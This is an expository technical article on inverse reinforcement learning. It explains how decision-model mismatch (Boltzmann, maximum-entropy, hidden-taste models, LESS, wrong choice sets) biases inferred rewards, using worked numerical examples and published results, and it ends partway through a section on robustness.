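# Model Mismatch and Structural Bias in Inverse Reinforcement Learning

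## How a reward is inferred from behaviour, and what must be assumed

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods that use a record of an agent's behaviour to infer what the agent wants. The agent, called the demonstrator, may be a person, an animal or a machine. The result is a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, with higher numbers for what the demonstrator prefers. IRL reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, in which an engineer supplies the reward function and an algorithm searches for behaviour that earns as much reward as possible. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formalised the inverse problem in 2000, though economists had by then studied nearly the same problem for more than a decade under the name of dynamic discrete choice.

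Biologists use IRL to study animals, and engineers use it for tasks whose reward is hard to write down. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) say the largest published application they know of is a 360-million-parameter model of travellers' route preferences, fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips.

Inferring a reward from behaviour requires a decision model, meaning a rule that specifies which behaviour follows from a given reward. The model is needed because the same choice can reflect a preference or a mistake. A man who takes the slow train may like the scenery, or he may have misread the timetable. If the decision model is wrong, the inferred reward can be wrong too, and observing more of his behaviour may not correct it.

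### States, actions and values

Nearly all of this work describes the demonstrator's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states (a student is at home, or in the library) and a set of actions (stay, or move). Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state s' after action a in state s. For example, a student who tries to move may stay at home because the bus doesn't come. A reward function R(s,a,s') assigns a numerical value to each such step. The process is "Markov" because the chance of each next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the student got there.

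A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 sets the weight on later rewards. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, so with γ = 0.9 a reward of 1 that arrives in ten steps is worth about 0.35 now.

A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state. Its action value Q(s,a) is the total discounted reward that the demonstrator can expect after taking a in s and following the policy from then on. The state value V(s) is the same expectation before the choice of action. A policy that does as well as possible has the optimal action value Q*, which satisfies the Bellman equation:

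Q*(s,a) = E[ R(s,a,s') + γ max_a' Q*(s',a') ]

Here E averages over next states. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action available afterwards, averaged over those states. Exactly one function Q* satisfies the equation for a given reward, so the reward determines the values. IRL has to work backwards from values to a reward.

### Three decision models

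According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), most IRL algorithms assume one of three decision models. The simplest, the optimality model, assumes that the demonstrator takes only actions that maximise Q*(s,a). People do not behave this way, because they make mistakes, forget things and run out of time.

The Boltzmann-rational model allows for mistakes, and makes costly ones rarer than cheap ones:

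π(a|s) = exp(βQ*(s,a)) / Σ_b exp(βQ*(s,b))

The inverse temperature β sets how sharply choices follow value. At β near 0 the demonstrator picks almost at random; at very high β it almost always picks the best action. (Some papers call β itself the temperature.)

In the maximum causal entropy (MCE) model, randomness is part of the goal. The demonstrator maximises

E[ Σ_t γ^t ( R(s_t,a_t,s_t+1) + αH(π(·|s_t)) ) ]

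where H(π) = −Σ_a π(a) log π(a) is the entropy of the action probabilities: zero when one action is certain, largest when all are equally likely. The weight α sets how much the demonstrator gives up to stay unpredictable. As a picture of human beings this sounds odd, but Skalse and Abate offer a defence of it. A traveller with limited powers of planning may prefer a direct train to a slightly faster route with several connections, because one mistake ruins the faster route. The entropy bonus roughly captures that preference for plans that survive errors.

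### Deriving the soft Bellman equation

The MCE objective leads to a formula that looks almost the same as the Boltzmann one. The derivation below follows *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026), which sets α to 1.

Take a single decision. Suppose action a is worth x_a, counting everything that comes later, and the demonstrator chooses probabilities q_a to maximise

Σ_a q_a x_a + αH(q)

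subject to the probabilities summing to 1. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to every q_a must equal the same constant, which gives x_a − α log q_a − α = constant. So log q_a is x_a/α plus a term common to all actions, and therefore

q_a = exp(x_a/α) / Σ_b exp(x_b/α)

Taking logs and rearranging shows that x_a − α log q_a equals α log Σ_b exp(x_b/α) for every action a. The objective is the average of x_a − α log q_a, so the most the demonstrator can achieve is α log Σ_b exp(x_b/α).

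Now put the decision inside a sequence. The worth of an action is its soft action value Q(s,a), and the worth of arriving in a state is

V(s) = α log Σ_a exp(Q(s,a)/α)

An action's value is its reward plus the discounted worth of the next state, so

Q(s,a) = E[ R(s,a,s') + γα log Σ_a' exp(Q(s',a')/α) ]

This is the soft Bellman equation. It has a single solution, because applying its right-hand side to any two candidate solutions shrinks the gap between them to at most γ times its previous size. The demonstrator's policy is proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/α). Researchers call such a demonstrator soft-optimal, and 1/α has the same role as β.

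The soft Bellman equation differs from the ordinary one only in replacing the maximum with a log of summed exponentials. The resulting value lies between the maximum and the maximum plus α times the log of the number of actions. With α = 1, a state that offers two actions worth 0 each has an ordinary value of 0 and a soft value of 0.69. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator can err in its current choice but values the future as if all its later choices will be optimal. A soft-optimal demonstrator takes its future randomness into account and treats it as a benefit. The two models coincide when only one decision remains.

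### From choice frequencies back to rewards

In both of the noisy models, the log of the odds between two actions is proportional to the difference in their values:

log( π(a|s) / π(b|s) ) = β( Q(s,a) − Q(s,b) )

with Q* for the Boltzmann-rational model and the soft Q for MCE. Suppose someone takes tea on 73% of mornings and coffee on 27%, and nothing later depends on the drink. The difference in value is then just the difference in reward. The log of 0.73/0.27 is about 1, so an observer who assumes β = 1 infers that tea is worth about 1 more than coffee. An observer who assumes β = 2 infers a gap of about 0.5. Under the optimality model the gap is exactly 0, because a person who takes only the best action, and takes both, must find them equally good. The record is the same in each case, and nothing in it favours one of these readings over the others.

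Sequential choices need more work, since a value now mixes today's reward with everything that follows. The usual tool is maximum likelihood: choose the reward under which the observed actions would have been most probable. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out the procedure for a reward that is a weighted sum of measurable features, such as distance or the number of hills on a route:

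1. Guess the weights.
2. Solve the soft Bellman equation for that guess and read off the policy.
3. Compute how much of each feature the policy collects on average, discounted over time.
4. Raise the weight of any feature that the demonstrator collects more of than the policy does, lower the others, and repeat.

The process stops when the feature totals agree.

Brian Ziebart, who introduced the method, derived it differently. Many policies match the demonstrator's feature totals, and he chose the one with the highest causal entropy, on the principle that an observer should assume no more structure than the data require. ("Causal" means that the entropy at each step depends only on what the demonstrator could know by then.) The reward weights are the multipliers on the matching constraints. For rewards that are linear in the features, the two derivations give the same answer. But Ziebart's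 principle is about what an observer should assume. Reading the fitted weights as the demonstrator's preferences turns the use of entropy into a claim about the demonstrator, which the principle does not justify.

### The economists' route: exact choice, hidden tastes

John Rust reached the same formulas in 1987 without assuming that the person values randomness. In his model, which extends Daniel McFadden's earlier work on one-off choices, the person optimises exactly, and the choices look noisy because the observer lacks information. On each occasion the reward for action a is r(s,a) + ε(a), where ε(a) is a temporary preference that the person knows but the observer cannot see. The person takes the action with the highest Q(s,a) + ε(a).

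Rust assumed that the tastes are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail, with mean 0 and scale σ. Under this assumption, the probability that action a is the best option is exp(Q(s,a)/σ) divided by the sum of such terms over all actions, and the expected value of the best option is σ log Σ_a exp(Q(s,a)/σ). Putting that expected value into the Bellman equation gives the soft Bellman equation again, with σ in place of α.

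The entropy term equals the expected value of the person's hidden taste for the action they choose. When the person takes action a, their hidden taste for a averages −σ log π(a|s). This average is higher for rarely chosen actions because the person needs a stronger passing taste to choose them. For the tea drinker with σ = 1, the average taste for tea on tea mornings is 0.31, and the average taste for coffee on coffee mornings is 1.31. Weighted by how often each happens, the overall average is 0.58, which is the entropy of a 73/27 split.

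Kang proves that the two accounts give the same values, the same policy and the same distribution of recorded behaviour, so no data on states and actions can distinguish them. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* (Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues, 2021) shows that Rust's estimation method, the nested fixed-point algorithm, is equivalent to MCE IRL when the reward is linear in its features.

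Economists tend to find the hidden-taste explanation easier to believe. Rawat and Rust say it is not clear why anyone should care about the entropy of their own policy, but they also acknowledge that the economists' assumptions are restrictive. Economists assume that tastes follow the Gumbel curve and are independent from one day to the next, largely because this keeps the computation manageable. Someone who goes off coffee for a whole week, for example, violates the independence assumption.

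### Mismatch, stated formally

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the definition that much of the later theory uses. Treat a decision model as a function that takes a reward and returns a policy. Let R* be the demonstrator's true reward, g the true model and f the model that the learner assumes. The demonstrator's policy is g(R*). A learner with unlimited data sees this policy exactly, and settles on some reward R_h that explains it under the assumed model:

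f(R_h) = g(R*)

If f and g differ, there is a model mismatch. Any resulting error in R_h is structural bias, which more data cannot remove because the data are already perfect.

In the tea drinker's case, suppose the true gap is 0.5 and the true β is 2, which yields the 73/27 split. A learner who assumes β = 1 infers a gap of 1, double the true value. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, for soft-optimal demonstrators, a wrong inverse temperature multiplies the whole reward by the ratio of the true value to the assumed one. This is a mild error, since doubling every reward changes no ranking. A learner who assumes optimality does worse, because it infers a gap of 0 and so misses the preference for tea. Whether a mismatch is tolerable therefore depends on how close the inferred reward must be to R*, which requires a measure of distance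 between rewards.

The definition also requires that the assumed model can produce the observed policy. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator gives every action a nonzero probability. If a person never takes some action, no finite reward reproduces their policy, and the result depends on the details of the algorithm.

Mismatch is usual when the demonstrators are human. Skalse and Abate note that human data differ observably from data generated by the standard models. They do not expect anyone to produce a fully correct model of human choice, except possibly in narrow domains.

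### Three ways to get the reward wrong

A wrong decision model is one source of error among three, and the other two have different cures.

The second source is ambiguity, because several rewards may explain the behaviour equally well. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes the extent of this ambiguity for several kinds of data. It persists even with unlimited data and a correct model. The third source is estimation bias. Thirty mornings of drinks give only a rough estimate of a 73% frequency, and an estimator may add its own distortions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) distinguishes a wrong decision model from a more technical fault, in which the functions the learner fits are too simple to represent the true policy or values. A richer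 class of functions fixes that fault but does not correct the decision model.

Ambiguity and model mismatch are easy to confuse because both remain even with infinite data. When the assumed model is right, the true reward R* solves the learner's equation, so it is always among the rewards that fit. When the model is wrong, R* may not be among them, so a learner can report every reward compatible with the data and still leave out the true one. The fit does not reveal this omission. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* notes that the reward implied by the wrong model is still well defined, but it need not be the agent's own.

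### Potential shaping

Potential shaping is the standard example of reward ambiguity. It adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for every step from s to s', where Φ is any function that assigns a number to each state. Along any path, each γΦ(s') cancels with the −Φ(s') from the next step, which is discounted by γ, leaving only −Φ of the starting state. This changes every policy's return by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

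In the student example, with γ = 0.9, let Φ be 0 at home and 10 in the library. The new reward adds 9 for arriving at the library and subtracts 1 for each further step there and 10 for going home. A student who arrives and stays forever gains 9 and then loses a discounted total of 9, and one who leaves at the next step also loses a discounted 9. Behaviour is therefore unchanged under all three decision models, even though the new reward appears to describe someone who loves arriving at the library and hates staying there.

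In the soft-optimal case, a short calculation gives every reward that fits. The policy satisfies α log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s). Solving for Q and subtracting the discounted future leaves

R(s,a) = α log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s')]

The data supply π but do not constrain V. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that each choice of V yields a reward compatible with the policy, and that no other rewards of this form are compatible. Setting V to 0 everywhere gives R = α log π, which fits perfectly but only restates how often the demonstrator takes each action.

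This ambiguity does little harm if the model is correct and the environment stays the same. Skalse and Abate prove that the Boltzmann-rational and MCE models each determine the reward up to potential shaping and changes that preserve the expected reward of every action, neither of which affects the ranking of policies. The optimality model determines the reward much less precisely, because two rewards can have the same optimal policies but rank all the others differently. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result for entropy-regularised demonstrators to continuous states and actions. It also finds that the data do not constrain the reward of actions the demonstrator never takes.

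Rawat and Rust stress that two rewards that fit equally well under one set of transition probabilities can predict different behaviour under another. This happens because the shaping term in the formula above averages V over next states, so it depends on the transition probabilities. Narrowing the set of rewards that fit takes further observations or outside information, such as an anchor action, whose reward the observer already knows in each state. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, recover the reward up to a constant from behaviour under two discount factors or in sufficiently different environments.

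### Imitation and preference

How much this matters depends on how the reward will be used. Skalse and Abate distinguish between using IRL to imitate the demonstrator and using it to find out what the demonstrator really wants.

When the goal is imitation, the error from a wrong behavioural model f can cancel out. The learner chooses the reward R_h so that f(R_h) equals the demonstrator's policy, so applying the same f to R_h returns that policy exactly, even if R_h is wrong. However, people often choose IRL over plain copying because they hope the imitator will cope with unfamiliar situations, where the error no longer cancels.

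Anyone who wants the preferences themselves has no such protection, because they will use the reward apart from the model that produced it. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars and has seldom changed it much, so there is little behaviour under other tax rates to copy. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues instead estimated car owners' preferences and used them to calculate how people would act, and how well off they would be, under taxes that nobody had tried. Any error in the estimated preferences would carry over into advice based on those calculations.

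The tea drinker shows the same thing on a smaller scale. A machine that serves tea on 73% of mornings and coffee on the rest reproduces the recorded frequencies exactly. But what an assistant should serve depends on why the drinker chose coffee on the other 27%. It should always bring tea if those choices were mistakes, and ask first if the drinker wanted coffee on those mornings.

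## Biases built into the soft-optimal and entropy-regularised models

In the MCE model, a demonstrator is more likely to take an action that leads to a state with many options, even if its reward is no higher. A learner that assumes this model subtracts the value of those options when inferring the action's reward. If the real person placed no value on them, the inferred reward is too low, sometimes low enough to reverse a preference.

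### The value of having options

Suppose someone chooses between two actions. Action A gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Action B gives a reward of 2 and leads to a state with four actions, each of which gives no reward and ends the episode. Take γ = 1 and α = β = 1. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator values A at 1 and B at 2, because the best action after B adds no reward. The log-odds of B over A are therefore 1, and the demonstrator picks B 73% of the time.

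Now give this record to a learner who assumes the MCE model. Four actions worth 0 each give the second state a soft value of ln 4 = 1.386, so the learner solves

R(B) + 1.386 − R(A) = 1

and finds that B is worth 0.386 less than A. In truth it is worth 1 more. The learner has concluded that the person prefers A, and takes B mostly for the sake of the four worthless actions that follow. More data only confirm the 73%. Potential shaping offers no way out either, since it can move reward between B and the actions after it but leaves the total along that path 0.386 below A.

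With n equally good follow-ups, the inferred gap is 1 − ln n, so three are enough to reverse the inferred order. The error shrinks as choices become less noisy. At α = 0.5 and β = 2, the bonus for four options is 0.69, and the learner gets the order right but infers a gap of 0.31. Bad options add little to the bonus. If three of the four follow-ups have a reward of −5, the soft value of the state at α = 1 falls to 0.02. The bias is therefore largest when a person has many options that are about equally good.

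If the demonstrator is soft-optimal and the learner assumes the Boltzmann-rational model, the error goes the other way. With the same rewards, the demonstrator would pick B 92% of the time, and the learner would infer a gap of 2.386. The ln 4 bonus isn't always a mistake, however. In the economists' version of the soft-optimal model, it is the average strength of the strongest of four passing tastes, which makes sense for four dishes on a menu but not for four identical doors.

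Counting paths gives the same result. Gleave and Toyer show that when each action's outcome is certain, the MCE model makes a path's probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward. Four paths run through B and one through A, so if all five have the same total reward, B is four times as likely as A.

Researchers disagree about whether people choose like this, and two groups have used nearly the same example to argue opposite sides. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) consider three equally good routes between two places, two of which share their first stretch. Under the Boltzmann-rational model, a driver takes the separate route 50% of the time and each of the others 25%, because the driver first picks a road, then picks again if it forks. Ziebart and colleagues consider this a defect because they think equally good routes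 should be equally likely, and because the percentages change on the return trip, where the forks come in a different order. Their model gives each route a probability of one third.

*Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mai, Chan and Jaillet, 2019) treats the equal one-third probabilities for the three routes as the defect. If the two overlapping routes differ by only a few metres, a driver would hardly regard them as two routes, so the sensible prediction is 50% for the separate route and 25% for each of the overlapping ones.

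Some evidence favours the path model. Ziebart and colleagues fitted it and the Boltzmann-rational model to GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, then tested both on 7,403 other trips. The path model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 77.3% for the Boltzmann-rational model. This is a small advantage in prediction, but the test can't show which model recovers the drivers' true rewards better, because nobody knows what those rewards are.

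Mai and colleagues propose a correction that lets the weight on entropy vary from state to state. The worth of a state becomes

V(s) = μ(s) log Σ_a exp(Q(s,a)/μ(s))

where μ(s) takes the place of α. When μ(s) is close to 0, extra options in that state add nothing. A small μ at the fork gives 50/25/25 for the overlapping routes, and a small μ after action B gives the true gap of 1. On taxi trips and a grid world, they report that this model recovers both rewards and trajectories better than the classical ones.

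The learner now has to infer μ as well, and the record may not determine its value. In the example with A and B, μ = 0 with a gap of 1 fits the record exactly as well as μ = 1 with a gap of −0.386. Mai and colleagues tie μ to measurable features of a state, such as how much a road overlaps with others, so that many states share a few parameters. This helps only if the features predict what people ignore.

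### Near-duplicates and the LESS correction

The same bias can arise in a single decision. Suppose a commuter likes the car and the bus equally, and two identical buses serve her route. She drives on half of her days and takes each bus on a quarter. With β = 1, a learner infers that the car is worth ln 2 ≈ 0.69 more than either bus, although the true difference is 0. With ten identical buses, it would infer a difference of ln 10 ≈ 2.3.

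Because there is only one decision, the Boltzmann-rational and MCE models are identical, and both give the wrong answer. If the analyst instead models the problem as two decisions, first car or bus and then which bus, the Boltzmann-rational model gives the correct difference of 0. The MCE model still gives 0.69 because it adds the value of a second choice to the bus. The Boltzmann-rational result therefore depends on how the analyst divides the problem into decisions.

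Gerard Debreu pointed out this problem with duplicates in a 1960 debate about choices between a few distinct options. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) argues that the problem is much worse in robotics, where people choose among continuous movements and every movement has near-duplicates. Some movements have far more near-duplicates than others. For example, a robot arm has few ways to squeeze between two obstacles but many ways to cross open space.

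Their model, LESS, divides the weight of each option by how crowded its neighbourhood is:

p(ξ) ∝ exp(R(ξ)) / Σ_ξ' s(ξ,ξ')

Here ξ is a trajectory, the sum runs over all available trajectories including ξ itself, and s(ξ,ξ') measures how similar two trajectories are. Similarity is highest when two trajectories have the same features and falls along a bell curve as their features move apart. In the commuter example, if identical options have similarity 1 and car and bus have similarity 0, the car's sum is 1 and each bus's sum is 2. Three equal rewards then produce the observed 50/25/25 split, so the learner infers no difference in reward.

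Bobu and colleagues tested this on people recruited online, 77 of whom passed an attention check. One group saw a grid with an obstacle in the middle and two good, mirror-image routes around it, and 47.5% of them went left. The other group saw the same grid with two more routes added on the right. The Boltzmann-rational model predicts that the share going left will fall to 23%, while LESS predicts no change. Of the 37 people in this group, 41% went left. That differs significantly from the Boltzmann-rational prediction but not from the LESS one, although with so few people the lack of a significant difference is only weak evidence for LESS.

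If these percentages are converted into rewards with β = 1, the first group's choices imply that the left route is worth 0.10 less than the right one. From the second group's choices, a Boltzmann-rational learner would infer that the left route is worth 0.73 more than the average right-hand route, even though the left route hasn't changed. LESS would infer that it is worth 0.36 less. The correction cuts the shift between groups from 0.83 to 0.26, but the task was simple enough that the experimenters could say in advance which routes were similar.

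Bobu and colleagues used simulations to check inferred rewards against known ones. They drew 1,200 sets of demonstrations from LESS and 1,200 from the Boltzmann-rational model, covering eight true rewards, and ran inference with both models on every set. Inference put more probability on the true reward when it used the model that had generated the demonstrations. LESS's correction for duplicates can therefore make inference worse if people don't respond to duplicates as it assumes. The correction also relies on a list of features. When the demonstrations depended on two extra features that the learner didn't know about, LESS still beat the Boltzmann-rational model, but Bobu and colleagues took this result "with a grain of salt."

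The simulations also showed that the Boltzmann-rational learner infers too little from a demonstration in a crowded region, because the many good alternatives there lead it to assign the demonstration a low probability under any reward. It infers too much from a demonstration in a sparse region, where there are few good alternatives.

In a final experiment, 12 people guided a seven-jointed robot arm as it carried a coffee mug. A learner can't list every possible movement of the arm, so it has to use a sample, and the reward it infers may depend on which sample it gets. For the task of keeping the mug away from a laptop, LESS inferred rewards more consistently than the Boltzmann-rational model across samples of 10, 30 or 100 movements, but showed no advantage with 300 or 1,000. When Bobu and colleagues pooled all 12 demonstrations, the Boltzmann-rational model was more consistent. They suspect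 that one or two demonstrations in sparse regions dominated its result every time. Consistency doesn't show that an inferred reward is correct, and with human demonstrators there was no true reward to compare it with.

### A wrong list of options

LESS assumes that the learner knows which options the person considered and only has to discount the similar ones. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) drops that assumption. In its example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because she never noticed a cheaper packet with more peanuts in it. A robot that assumes she compared the two infers that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. If the robot knew she had seen only one packet, it would correctly infer nothing about her taste in peanuts.

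In the Boltzmann-rational formula, the list of options appears only in the sum in the denominator. If the list is wrong, the value of the chosen option stays the same, but the learner compares it with the wrong set of options.

Freedman and colleagues measured the harm from using the wrong list of routes in four simulated grid worlds containing lava. A simulated person demonstrated the best route on her own list, and a robot used a different list to infer how she felt about lava and route length. They computed the robot's regret, which is how much less true reward it earned than it would have with the correct list. Regret can be negative because a wrong list sometimes happens to bring the robot's inference closer to the truth. Each row below covers 24 random cases.

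| The robot's list, compared with the person's | Is the best option on the person's list? | Mean regret | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lacks some of her options | Yes | 0.04 | 0.49 |
| Has extra options | Yes | −0.04 | 0.49 |
| Lacks some and has extra ones | Yes | −0.001 | 0.60 |
| Has extra options | No | 0.23 | 0.64 |
| Lacks some and has extra ones | No | 2.06 | 6.38 |

The median regret was 0 in every row, so a wrong list often made no difference to what the robot did. But one case in the last row had a regret of 24.7, while the worst case in the row above had a regret of 1.6.

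The severe cases arise when the person's choice is the worst option on the robot's list. Suppose she can offer only two routes, both long and through lava, and she picks the one with slightly less lava. The robot's list contains that route and several shorter ones with less lava, but not the route she rejected, so the robot infers that she wants long walks through lava. If the list had included the rejected route, the robot would have had at least one piece of evidence that she dislikes lava.

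A theorem covers the harmless cases. If the person would make the same choice from either list, and any pair of lists is as likely to occur one way round as the other, then the average regret is exactly 0. The proof swaps the two lists. Whatever the robot loses by wrongly using the second list in place of the first, it gains by wrongly using the first in place of the second. This is why the numbers in the first two rows are equal and opposite. The result is narrow, because people overlook options far more often than robots do, so real mistakes are not symmetric.

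Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err towards a long list, since this makes the severe cases less likely. This is reasonable insurance, but the table gives no reason to expect a long list to help otherwise, because a mean of −0.04 over 24 cases is indistinguishable from 0 given the spread. Their test of a realistic human bias is also evidence against the advice. In that test, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, because she took "goal" to mean the end. The robot's list also included a route that avoided the lava and never reached the goal. The robot assumed she had rejected that route, so it misjudged her feelings about lava and incurred a regret of 0.67.

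A long list of routes also includes more near-duplicates, and some routes have more of them than others. In the taxi study, Ziebart and colleagues instead compared each trip only with a limited class of reasonably good routes, partly for speed and partly to exclude routes that go round in circles. Both choices make an assumption about which routes drivers consider, and that assumption affects the inferred rewards.

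### When luck looks like choice

The taxi study treated the road network as deterministic: a driver who turns left ends up on the road to the left. When outcomes are random, the path model of 2008 goes wrong in a new way. It gives each path a probability proportional to

exp(total reward) × (product of the transition probabilities along the path)

Ziebart and colleagues reached this formula by imagining that every random outcome is drawn in advance. The world is then deterministic, and the path model applies. The exact answer averages over all possible sets of outcomes, which is usually too much to compute. They therefore assumed that the normalising sum is the same for every set, and said that this requires randomness to have only a limited effect on behaviour.

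Where randomness matters more, the formula treats good luck as something a demonstrator can choose. Gleave and Toyer give the example of a risky shortcut with a reward of 1 half of the time and −100 otherwise. The path that ends well has a weight of 0.5 × exp(1), as though the demonstrator could guarantee that outcome by giving up ln 2 ≈ 0.69 in reward. If the alternative is a safe action with a reward of 0, the formula gives the lucky path 58% of the total probability. No demonstrator could achieve that, since even someone who always took the shortcut would be lucky only half of the time.

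A fair bet illustrates the effect on inferred rewards. Suppose a demonstrator can take 0 for certain or flip a coin to win 3 or lose 3, and is indifferent, so she bets half of the time. Her record contains 50% safe outcomes, 25% wins and 25% losses. A learner that uses the 2008 formula, with the reward for the safe outcome fixed at 0, fits this record perfectly by assigning a reward of 0 to both winning and losing. It treats wins and losses as equally desirable because they occur equally often. The same thing happens whatever the stakes and odds, because the coin determines the proportions of wins and losses.

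The learner still gets the average value of the bet right. The error matters when someone applies the inferred rewards to a setting where the demonstrator can avoid the coin flip. Given a choice between a certain win and a certain loss, she would take the win, but the learner predicts that she would be indifferent.

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, repaired this by allowing each action to depend only on what the demonstrator knows at the time. In the 2008 version, the value of an action is

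R(s,a) + log Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) exp(V(s'))

and in the 2010 version it is

R(s,a) + Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) V(s')

with γ = α = 1 in both. The first takes the log of an average of exponentials, which the best outcome dominates. The second takes a plain average. For the risky shortcut the first gives 0.31 and the second gives −49.5. In the fair bet, the causal version fixes only the average of the two outcomes, at 0, and leaves the stakes open. That is all the record can support.

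The paper also proves that the causal version has the smallest worst-case log-loss among all predictors that use only the information revealed so far. Log-loss is a penalty that grows as the predictor gives less probability to what happens. The 2008 approach has no such guarantee.

The entropy of a whole trajectory comes partly from the demonstrator's choices and partly from the environment. Maximising the total favours actions with unpredictable results, and *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) warns that policies learned this way can steer towards highly random states simply because they are random. Causal entropy avoids this bias by counting only the entropy that comes from the demonstrator's choices.

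The 2008 model is still in use. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics text, presents a trajectory-level version for stochastic environments. Gleave and Toyer point out that guided cost learning, a popular method for problems too large to solve exactly, builds on the 2008 model and so has a sound basis only in deterministic environments. Adversarial IRL, its best-known successor, can start from the causal model, but many of its main results hold only without randomness. These limits may not matter much for a robot arm in a simulator, but they could for a driver in traffic.

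### What the hidden-taste assumptions leave out

The causal version removes the confusion between luck and choice, but it keeps the soft Bellman equation and therefore the bonus for options and the duplicates problem. In Rust's hidden-taste account, both arise because every action gets its own taste. Two identical buses get separate tastes, which gives the commuter two chances of feeling strongly drawn to a bus, even though in reality someone in the mood for one would also be in the mood for the other.

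The shape of the Gumbel curve matters mainly for rare choices. Suppose tastes follow a normal distribution with the same variance. If a person chooses the better of two options 73% of the time, the true utility gap between them is 1.1, and a learner who assumes Gumbel tastes infers 1.0. If she chooses it 99.9% of the time, the true gap is 5.6 and the learner infers 6.9. No single rescaling corrects both estimates, so the error distorts the inferred relative strength of her preferences.

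A more serious assumption is that tastes don't last. Imagine a drinker who goes through coffee phases and tea phases, and who has the same drink as the day before on 90% of days. She doesn't value repetition itself. A learner that includes yesterday's drink in the state, and assumes her tastes are drawn independently each morning, can explain the long runs only by inferring that repeating a drink is worth ln 9 ≈ 2.2 to her. If the café runs out of coffee for a day in the middle of a coffee phase and she drinks tea instead, the learner predicts with 90% probability that she will have tea again the next morning, but she will probably go straight back to coffee.

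Some of these assumptions are much harder to relax than others. Allowing a shared taste for similar options is fairly easy. The state-dependent weight of Mai and colleagues keeps a closed formula for the choice probabilities, and LESS adds only a table of similarities. Both methods require someone to specify what makes two options similar.

Changing the shape of the curve takes more computation. When tastes are normally distributed, there is no simple formula for the average value of the best option, so a computer has to approximate an integral with one dimension per action in every state, and repeat this for each trial reward.

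Persistent tastes take the most computation to allow, because a taste that lasts until tomorrow affects today's plans and so becomes part of the state. With four actions and ten grid levels for each taste, the number of states grows 10,000-fold. According to Rawat and Rust, efficient methods for integrating over persistent tastes exist but remain burdensome. An alternative, proposed in 2009 by two groups working on Bayesian estimation, is to simulate the hidden tastes along with the unknown rewards. This lets the analyst relax both the Gumbel and independence assumptions. The analyst still has to specify how tastes persist, and a wrong specification would bring back the same kind of error.

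Rawat and Rust also mention an explanation that doesn't require hidden tastes. Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay showed that exponential choice probabilities can arise when learning about the options before choosing takes effort, which their model measures using entropy. On this view, the 27% of mornings with coffee could be mornings when the drinker didn't think hard enough to notice that she would have preferred tea. But their model covers a single choice. Extending it to a sequence would require tracking the person's beliefs about each option and how they change with experience, which the standard soft Bellman equation leaves out.

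## Which mismatches change the inferred preferences

Some wrong decision models do little harm. A learner with the wrong β may infer that the tea drinker's preference for tea is twice as strong as it is, but it still infers that tea comes first. But a learner that gives value to worthless options can infer the opposite of what the person wants. For each of the three standard decision models a learner might assume, Skalse and Abate worked out which true models lead only to harmless errors.

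### Two standards for a harmless error

An error is harmless under the weaker of the two standards if the inferred reward R_h and the true reward R* have the same optimal policies. This is enough for anyone who will compute and follow an optimal policy for R_h. The stricter standard also requires R_h and R* to rank all other policies in the same order, which matters whenever an optimal policy can't be achieved.

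Suppose a diner values curry at 3, soup at 2 and liver at 0, and a learner infers 3, 0 and 2. The learner identifies the best dish but ranks the other two in the wrong order. A waiter who relies on this ranking will serve the right dish while there is curry, but will bring liver instead of soup when the curry runs out.

Both standards apply to one environment and one discount factor. Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards rank all policies the same way exactly when some combination of potential shaping, multiplication by a positive number, and redistribution turns one into the other. Redistribution moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's expected reward.

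As before, let f be the assumed model and g the true one. By either standard, f is robust to g if every reward R_h that satisfies f(R_h) = g(R*) is equivalent to R*, whatever R* is. The definition also requires that f identify the reward up to equivalence when f is the correct model, and that f can produce every policy that g produces. So f can be robust to g only if a learner who knew g could recover an equivalent reward from the same data.

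Lemma 2.2, the main tool in the paper, gives a simple test. Provided that f passes the test on its own data, it is robust to a different model g if and only if

g(R) = f(t(R)) for every reward R

where t is some function that replaces each reward with an equivalent one. In other words, the demonstrator must behave exactly as the assumed model predicts for an equivalent reward.

To prove this, first suppose the condition holds. The learner then sees f(t(R*)) and infers a reward that produces the same behaviour under f as t(R*), which is equivalent to R*. Conversely, suppose f is robust to g, and let t(R) be the reward the learner would infer from a demonstrator whose reward is R. Then t(R) is always equivalent to R, and f(t(R)) equals g(R) because the learner chose t(R) to fit the behaviour.

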